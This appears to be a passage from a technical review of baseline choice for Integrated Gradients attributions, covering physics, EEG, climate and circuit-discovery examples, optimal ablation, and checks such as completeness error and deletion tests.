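Units and physical limits complicate the choice of baseline for tables of measurements. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from background events, which come from known processes. The features include momenta, masses and distances between particles.

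An all-zero baseline makes little sense for particle collision data. Some features can't be zero, and for an angle between −π and π, zero is a direction like any other. No real collision has zeros for every feature. Physicists also specifically want to know how signal events differ from background events.

Bardhan and colleagues therefore ran IG with about 200 background events as baselines, roughly 20 from each of ten processes, and averaged the attributions. One version weighted the processes equally, and another weighted them by cross-section, which determines how often each process occurs in the collider. They averaged the results over 5,000 signal events.

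With all three baselines, the top feature was the total momentum at right angles to the beam, which is distinctly higher in signal events. With the zero baseline, the top five did not include the momentum of the lepton (an electron or similar particle) or the missing energy, both of which were also expected to matter. The zero baseline and the equally weighted average both ranked the masses of the jets (sprays of particles) highly, although these barely separate signal from background. Only the average weighted by cross-section ranked them much lower, so the choice of weights can matter as much as the decision to average.

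To check the rankings, they retrained the network on only the top k features. The features ranked using either average gave higher accuracy than those from the zero baseline until k reached about 15, and the top 12 from either average were enough for nearly full performance. The difference between the two averages was small. Retraining shows which features are useful for the task, but the original network may have relied on others that carry the same information. An ablation test on the original network showed no clear pattern, probably because many features overlap.

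### Brain recordings

The choice of baseline seems to matter less in a study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to distinguish 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people. Each input was a two-second recording from 19 electrodes, with 400 values per electrode.

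One study of multichannel voltage recordings describes a baseline of zeros as the complete absence of a signal. Because the study standardised each channel, zero is the channel's average voltage, and the baseline is a flat line. The study's alternative was Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. This noise keeps the typical range of voltages but destroys the rhythms.

They report that the ranking of the electrodes remained similar between baselines, with little change among the top one, three or five. However, the methods section describes zero and noise baselines, while the results compare zero with "subject-specific local baselines", so it's unclear whether the agreement applies to noise.

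Some agreement between the electrode rankings would be expected anyway, because Šarčević and Frid took absolute values of the attributions and averaged them over time, people and models before ranking. After standardisation, all channels vary by about the same amount, so for a linear model, either baseline would give a ranking roughly by the size of the channels' weights. The two baselines could still give different results for which moments in a recording mattered, or in which direction.

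### An average state that never occurs

For weather and climate models, the mean state looks like a natural reference, but it may be physically impossible. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, demonstrate the problem with the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − 8z/3

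The system's states circle around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings and switch between them unpredictably. In the original units, the system never visits the zero state. If the user standardises the data, zero becomes the mean state.

The mean state is no better in this case. The two lobes mirror each other, so x and y both average about zero over a long run. If x and y both start at exactly zero, the equations keep them there, so the system never circles either lobe. Meanwhile, z falls by about half in 0.25 time units, the forecast period in the study.

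With the mean baseline, IG also gives all the variables little attribution near x = y = 0, because states there are close to the mean. Yet small changes in this region decide which lobe the system enters next, and the plain gradients are largest there.

Higgs and colleagues also checked IG against a physical reference, which they computed by replacing the network's gradients in the IG formula with derivatives from the true equations. The sizes of the attributions from IG and related methods correlated with this reference at 0.86 or more, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 when the reference came from a different formula, such as input times gradient. This agreement shows that the network has learned the right derivatives along the path, but it can't justify the mean baseline, because the physical reference uses the same baseline.

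They suggest several alternatives, including the average for the time of year, a reference forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts. They also review a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of local temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the attributions highlighted the tropics and subtropics, which are the parts of the planet farthest above freezing. With the average map for 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, the attributions highlighted land and the oceans at middle latitudes, where the warming since then mattered most to the network. The second baseline is a real past climate and is more useful for explaining climate change.

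### Between internal layers

IG can also start at a hidden layer. The formula stays the same, but the input is the layer's activations h, the baseline is a list of activations h′, and the function to explain is the rest of the network, G.

Researchers use scores like this to look for circuits, small sets of components that together perform a task. A component can be a single unit or a larger part, such as an attention head, which moves information between tokens.

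A zero activation represents a component that outputs nothing, and a mean activation represents the component's usual output. An activation from an altered prompt represents what the component would have output if the relevant information had been different. In a made-up example, G = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ is 5 for every prompt and h₂ is 1 for this prompt, 0 on average and −1 for the altered prompt.

| Baseline | Values | Attribution of h₁ | Attribution of h₂ |
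|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | (5, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Altered prompt | (5, −1) | 0 | 2 |

With a zero baseline, h₁ seems by far the most important component. It supplies most of the output, but it behaves the same way for every prompt, so it can't explain what is special about this one. The zero baseline may still be useful for finding out which parts the model can do without.

Mean baselines for different layers are generally inconsistent, because passing one layer's mean through the model doesn't give the next layer's mean. Suppose a unit outputs −1 or 1 equally often and the next layer applies ReLU. The unit's mean is 0, and ReLU turns that into 0, but the next layer's own mean is 0.5. Attributions at the two layers therefore sum to different totals. Using an altered prompt as the baseline avoids this, since the activations for every layer come from a single run of the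 model. The entropy-based baseline of Schrouff and colleagues is another option when the model is a classifier.

### Finding circuits with altered prompts

Activation patching measures a component's importance directly. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the component's activation with the one from an altered prompt, and records how the output changes. Large models have so many connections that testing each one this way is slow.

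Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from one gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the score for a component c as

(a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L(x)/∂a_c

where a_c is its activation, x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one and L is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. A single gradient can be a poor guide. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for a task about code documentation accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects, and they were about twice as large as they should have been.

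*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which replaces EAP's single gradient with an average of gradients along a path from the altered prompt to the original. Using m steps requires m times as many gradients. EAP-IG is particularly useful when L measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original one. That divergence is smallest at the original prompt, so the gradient there is zero and plain EAP would score every component at zero.

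EAP-IG differs slightly from IG between activations. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), its path is a straight line between the two prompts' input embeddings. Activations generally follow a curve as the input moves along that line, but the formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between their endpoints. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a hidden unit computes a = x², and the output is a². IG on the activation gives the unit a score of 1, which is the full change in output. EAP-IG averages the gradient 2a = 2x² over x and gives 2/3 (with the sign chosen to match IG). EAP-IG scores can therefore fail to add up to the full change in output even with many steps, so completeness can't be used to check them.

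The name EAP also covers two baselines. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* and *Wired for Overconfidence* write the plain EAP score as the activation times its gradient. Because this score doesn't use the difference between two prompts, it measures each activation from zero. In the table above, it would rank h₁ first, while the version with the altered prompt would give h₁ a score of 0.

### Optimal ablation

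An altered prompt has to match the original token by token, and someone has to decide what to change. That is easy for a toy task and hard for a general behaviour. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a replacement that doesn't need altered prompts. They replace the component's activation with a constant a* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over the prompts X in a task:

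a* = argminₐ E[loss(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the normal prediction and M(X, a) is the prediction with the component fixed at a. The search starts at the component's mean activation and uses gradient descent.

Replacing an activation can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The model may then treat the prompt as a different one, or reach an internal state that never occurred in training. Every constant deletes all the component's information about the prompt, so any difference in damage between two constants must come from spoofing.

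They prove that no replacement that ignores the prompt, even a random one, has a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. In each test sentence, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The altered prompts use different names. For each replacement, the table shows how closely its ranking of components agrees with the ranking from altered prompts. The last column shows the loss caused by the optimal constant as a share of the loss caused by that replacement, for the median component.

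| Replacement | Rank correlation with altered prompts | Loss from the optimal constant, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Activation from a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Altered prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical component, setting the activation to zero did about nine times as much damage as setting it to the optimal constant. By Li and Janson's argument, about 89% of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. Zero ablation also produced the ranking of components that least resembled the one from altered prompts, so it changes which components seem to matter as well as how much they seem to matter.

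Zero and the mean can both mislead. Suppose a component outputs −1 or 1 equally often, and the later layers square it. The model's output is always 1, so the component's information makes no difference. The component's mean is 0, a value it never takes, and replacing the activation with 0 changes the model's output to 0, which makes the component look essential. The optimal constant is −1 or 1, and neither changes the output. IG similarly gives the component an attribution of 1 from a baseline of 0, and 0 from a baseline of −1 or 1.

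If the whole output depended on a single component, and that component could produce any prediction, its optimal constant would give the best constant prediction for the task. This is Hentschel's definition of a neutral prediction, except that Li and Janson measure the loss against the model's own predictions instead of the true answers. When other components still carry information, the output can be far from neutral.

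Using a* as a baseline for IG would take some care. The value of a* depends on the prompts that make up the task, and several constants can be equally good, as −1 and 1 are in the example. Ablation evaluates the model only at the replacement value, while IG uses gradients along the path from that value to the real activation. In the example, a path from −1 to 1 crosses 0, the state that ablating with an optimal constant avoids.

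## Checking a baseline and the attributions it gives

The same checks apply whether the baseline is a black image, an altered prompt or an optimised activation. The compute they need ranges from one run of the model to training a model for the purpose.

### The model's output at the baseline

Run the model on the baseline and record the output to explain, F(x′), all the class probabilities and their entropy. Then measure how far these probabilities, q, are from the chosen neutral prediction, n:

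KL(q‖n) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/nₖ)

If the neutral prediction is equal probabilities for all C classes, this divergence is log C − H, so it gives no information beyond the entropy H. Otherwise, the two measures can disagree about how neutral a baseline is. In the screening example, a baseline scan with a 50% predicted probability of disease has maximum entropy, but its divergence from the class frequencies is 0.51. If the predicted probability is 10%, the share of patients who have the disease, the divergence is zero although the entropy is lower.

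This check catches baselines that look empty to people but that the model doesn't treat as empty. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave ResNet-50 eight common "empty" images, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

A text baseline made of repeated tokens is a different input for every text length, so measuring the model's output at one length isn't enough. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) plots the output for several baselines against the number of tokens. It recommends the zero baseline, partly because the model's output for it stays low, although the mask baseline did best in the test of how many steps IG needs.

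With many baselines, it is useful to record the output for each one as well as the average, because confident predictions can average out to a neutral one. A baseline with a neutral output can still contain opposing evidence or content copied from the input. For images, it helps to look at the baseline and at the difference x − x′.

### Completeness error and the number of steps

The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the computed attributions and F(x) − F(x′). The exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so this gap equals the error of the numerical integral, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves.

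*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives an upper limit on this error for a straight path:

error ≤ L‖x − x′‖² / (2m)

L limits how quickly the gradient changes along the path. With L = 4 and a distance of 3, the error is at most 0.18 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 200. This error bound doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, because their gradients jump, but the error should still shrink as the number of steps increases. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports that the error of its own method roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled.

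The number of steps needed depends on the model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps on four language models and settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral but 1,000 for Qwen. The number can also depend on the baseline. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, used 512 steps for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients, whereas using 2,048 steps for every baseline would have taken 262,144.

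A small completeness error doesn't guarantee accurate attributions, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, the exact attributions for F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) are 1 and −1. IG gives 2 and −2 with one step, and 1.1 and −1.1 with ten. The completeness error is zero each time, because the attributions sum to zero and F is zero at both the input and the baseline.

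Comparing the attributions at m and 2m steps reveals this problem. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares both the attributions and the ranking of the inputs in this way for weather models. In a hurricane example, four steps recovered 99.42% of the predicted temperature change, but the completeness error varied considerably between cases, so the paper suggests eight. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output among routes through a network instead of among pixels. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, its completeness error was below 1% of the output difference at eight steps, the fewest tested. The paper still uses 64 steps, after also checking that the top-ranked routes had stabilized by then.

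### Why a small error doesn't show a good baseline

Cui and Fan propose judging explanations by their completeness error, which they call attribution error, instead of by deletion tests or agreement with what people consider important. But for IG, this error measures only how accurately the integral is approximated. With enough steps, it approaches zero whether the baseline is a black image, random noise or a photograph of a microscope. Sarpong and Commey describe the completeness check as trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by definition.

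A method other than IG can have zero attribution error and still give an absurd explanation. For example, it could assign the whole difference F(x) − F(x′) to the top-left pixel of every photograph, or divide it equally among all pixels.

Cui and Fan explained the outputs of the object detector DETR on 1,194 photographs, starting IG from the features of either its ResNet part or its encoder, which comes later in the network. They used 256 steps, or 2,000 when the relative error was above 0.5.

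| Output explained | Average error, ResNet features | Average error, encoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.271 | 0.029 |
| Left edge of the box | 95.9 | 29.3 |
| Bottom edge of the box | 48.7 | 15.0 |

The errors are larger for the ResNet features, probably because more of the nonlinear network lies between them and the output. An average error of 0.271 in a probability is a warning that the attributions don't yet sum to the change in the output from the baseline to the input.

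The table doesn't show that the encoder features give a better explanation, and Cui and Fan don't claim it does. They argue that features from any layer explain the output equally well, and that the maps differ because the layers represent different stages of processing. But if very different maps can all pass, we can't use the measure to choose between them, or between maps from different baselines.

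### Repeating the search from several starting points

If an optimisation produced the baseline, you can repeat it from several starting points, such as black, white, noise and a few training images. If the method starts from the input, you can add a little noise to the input instead. You can then run IG on the same input from each baseline and compare the attributions, for example by their rank correlation or the overlap between their top features.

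If the runs reach different entropies, some probably stalled. If they all reach the target but give different attributions, as in the linear classifier with many neutral inputs, the target doesn't determine the baseline. The user can then add a rule for choosing one or average over the runs.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a baseline is sensible. A strong penalty on distance from the input tends to lead every run to the same nearby point, whether or not that point is a sensible reference. Runs that start from similar points can also reach the same poor solution.

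### Trying other defensible baselines

The next check is to repeat the explanation with other baselines that fit the same question. For "Why is this house's price above average?", one could use random houses from the training data or only houses with an average predicted price. If the new baseline changes the question, a different answer isn't an error. Sarpong and Commey count baseline dependence as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or present an attribution as canonical when it depends on the baseline.

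It helps to report each feature's lowest and highest attributions across baselines as well as the average. Suppose that, over five baselines, floor area gets attributions between 0.7 and 1.0 and the age of the house gets between −0.4 and 0.5. Floor area raised the predicted price relative to all five baselines. The sign of the attribution for age depends on the baseline, which an average close to zero would hide.

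Comparing baselines requires looking at the attributions as well as the test scores. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested its variant of IG with twelve baselines. On the vision model EVA-02, the deletion scores for the five single-colour baselines were all between 0.537 and 0.538, but attribution maps with the same score can highlight different pixels. Scores from different tests can also conflict. A baseline made by window permutation, which shuffles the image, had the worst deletion score of the twelve (0.659) but the best score on another test, AIC.

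Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two explanations concern the same output and use the same features before treating a disagreement between them as real. The next steps are to compare the explanations' baselines and measure each one's numerical error against a run with more steps or samples.

A small spread shows only that the chosen baselines give similar attributions, which could all share the same error. For an image of a killer whale, baselines of black, dark grey and a very dark photograph would all give little attribution to most of its black skin.

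### Deletion and insertion with different replacement values

Deletion and insertion tests compare the attributions with the model's behaviour, but they use their own baseline, the value that replaces a removed pixel. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. They tried 11 replacements, including single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies.

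The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the choice of replacement pixels. Their insertion ranking was more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more reliable. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and on average 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data, as measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. A method can therefore do well on insertion if its first few pixels quickly produce something the network recognises. Most of the deletion score came from images more like the training data.

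A repeat of the experiment on a vision transformer (ViT) used nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. Compared with ResNet-50, deletion was equally unstable and insertion was less stable.

### The proof for linear models

The ranking can depend on the replacement even in a linear model, F(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

For the proof, the deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each removal. With d features, the drop from the first feature removed lowers all d outputs in the sum, the drop from the second lowers d − 1 of them, and the drop from the last lowers only one. The score is therefore lowest when the features with the largest drops are removed first.

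When the replacement is zero, the drop is wᵢxᵢ. Picard and colleagues show that IG from a zero baseline, gradient times input, and the masking methods occlusion and RISE all rank the features of a linear model by wᵢxᵢ. All four get the best possible score.

Picard and colleagues then consider adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. This changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, so the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that ranking features by their gradients is optimal, but the direction seems reversed. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the lowest score comes from removing the features with the smallest weights first.

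A made-up example shows both effects. The model is F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂, the input is (0.9, 0.6), and lower scores are better.

| Replacement | Score if x₁ goes first | Score if x₂ goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| White (1) | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Added noise, on average | 6.2 | 6.7 |

The gradients are 1 and 2, so they rank x₂ first, which is the better order for black and the worse one for added noise. In the experiments with ResNet-50 and ViT, the noise replaced the pixels instead of being added to them. For a linear model, replacing pixels with uniform noise has the same average effect as replacing them with mid-grey.

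### When the replacement matches the baseline

In a linear model, replacing feature i with its baseline value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the attribution IG gives that feature from the baseline r. IG from r therefore gets the best possible deletion score when the test replaces pixels with their values in r.

This holds for any r, including a photograph of a microscope, so scoring best on a matched test such as Tan's doesn't show that a baseline lacks information. In a deep network, removing one feature can change the effect of another, so a match doesn't guarantee the best score, though it may still help.

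Other attribution methods can have the same advantage. Value Zeroing measures how a language model's prediction changes when its features are set to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the method should in theory be unbeatable on tests that zero features and record the change in probability. The paper instead records how often the predicted class changes. This may weaken the advantage, because a large change in probability doesn't always change the class.

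Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't stop the ranking of attribution methods from depending on the replacement. Picard and colleagues found this with 10 replacements and 12 methods. The DiffID scores in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* are differences of this kind. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also uses the difference as its main score, but it measures how that score changes with the replacement.

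### Choosing a replacement

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information, which they measure by the fall in the logits, while keeping the image close to the training data. Among the standard replacements, those that did better on one criterion did worse on the other.

Filling the removed part of an image with a generative model doesn't reliably help. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the test removes the snow, the generative model may fill the space with more snow, so the classifier's evidence remains.

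Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that brings the activations just before the classifier's last layer to zero. The logits then depend only on that layer's bias terms, which are the same for every input. To keep the image natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and changes only the phases. The resulting image differs between models and achieved a better trade-off between the two criteria than the standard replacements.

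This remedy has limits. Zero activations give equal class probabilities only if the bias terms are equal, and the search may not find the best image. The linear argument still applies, so a test that uses this image would favour IG with the same image as its baseline.

It is safer to repeat the test with several replacements, including some that match none of the baselines under comparison, and to report every ranking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that two methods consistently did best on deletion for breast MRI scans, but which of them came first depended on the replacement. The study then switched to attention masking, which makes a transformer ignore the removed parts of the image. This avoids choosing a colour, although a model trained only on complete images may still behave oddly.

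### Tasks with known answers

In a synthetic task, such as Tan's toy tables, the researcher can compare the attributions with features known to be important. But the model may have learned a different rule from the one that generated the data, so the researcher first has to confirm that the model relies on the planted signal, as Bastings and colleagues did for their planted words.

The planted signal should also include values that a baseline might match. If a model ignores a feature, IG gives that feature zero attribution from any baseline, because its gradient is always zero. A bad baseline is more likely to leave a feature that matters without attribution. For example, an image task could mark one class with a black square and another with a white square. A black baseline would give the black square no attribution, and a task with only white squares would not expose this failure.

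Even when we know which features are important, we may not know what their attributions should be. In the product x₁x₂, for example, both features matter, but how credit is divided between them depends on the baseline. A synthetic task can still test whether the important features rank above the others.

Synthetic data may also be too simple to support claims about real evidence. *XU-RS* reports that its original synthetic data was enough to check the attribution calculations but not to establish that the method reliably recovers meaningful evidence.

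### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for attribution studies. For IG, a short version that adds the checks above would include:

- the model, the input and the exact output explained, such as the logit of a named class
- what counts as a feature, and whether the map shows signed, absolute or smoothed values
- the baseline or reference distribution, the number of baselines and the question they answer
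- the output, the entropy and the distance from the neutral prediction at each baseline
- the path, the number of steps, the completeness error and any random seeds
- the spread of attributions over starting points and other defensible baselines
- whether the attributions change when random weights replace the trained ones
- at least one test of faithfulness and one of stability, with every replacement value
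- the known failure modes that could affect the result

The check with random weights needs some care for IG, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ doesn't depend on the model. An outline of the object can therefore remain in the map even when the gradients have changed completely.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with IG on ResNet-50. The example specifies a blurred baseline with σ = 30 pixels, 200 steps, an integration error below 1% and an insertion score of 0.74. It omits the model's output at the blurred image, so a reader can't tell whether the baseline was neutral. It also omits the starting image for the insertion test, which may or may not have been the same blurred image.

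The table below lists common symptoms and where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Completeness error is large but falls with more steps | Too few steps |
| Completeness error levels off above zero | Random layers such as dropout are still active, or the software used two different baselines |
| Completeness error is small but the attributions change with more steps | Errors in different features cancel |
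| Every attribution is close to zero | The baseline is very close to the input, or the output is flat between them |
| Areas of one colour get no attribution | The baseline has the same colour there |
| The map contains a shape that isn't in the input | The baseline contains an object or optimiser texture |
| Speckle moves between runs | Too few random baselines |
| Searches reach the same entropy but give different attributions | Many inputs have the target prediction |
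| A feature's sign changes between baselines | The baselines ask different questions, or lie on opposite sides of the input |
| A baseline wins with only one replacement value | The replacement resembles the baseline |
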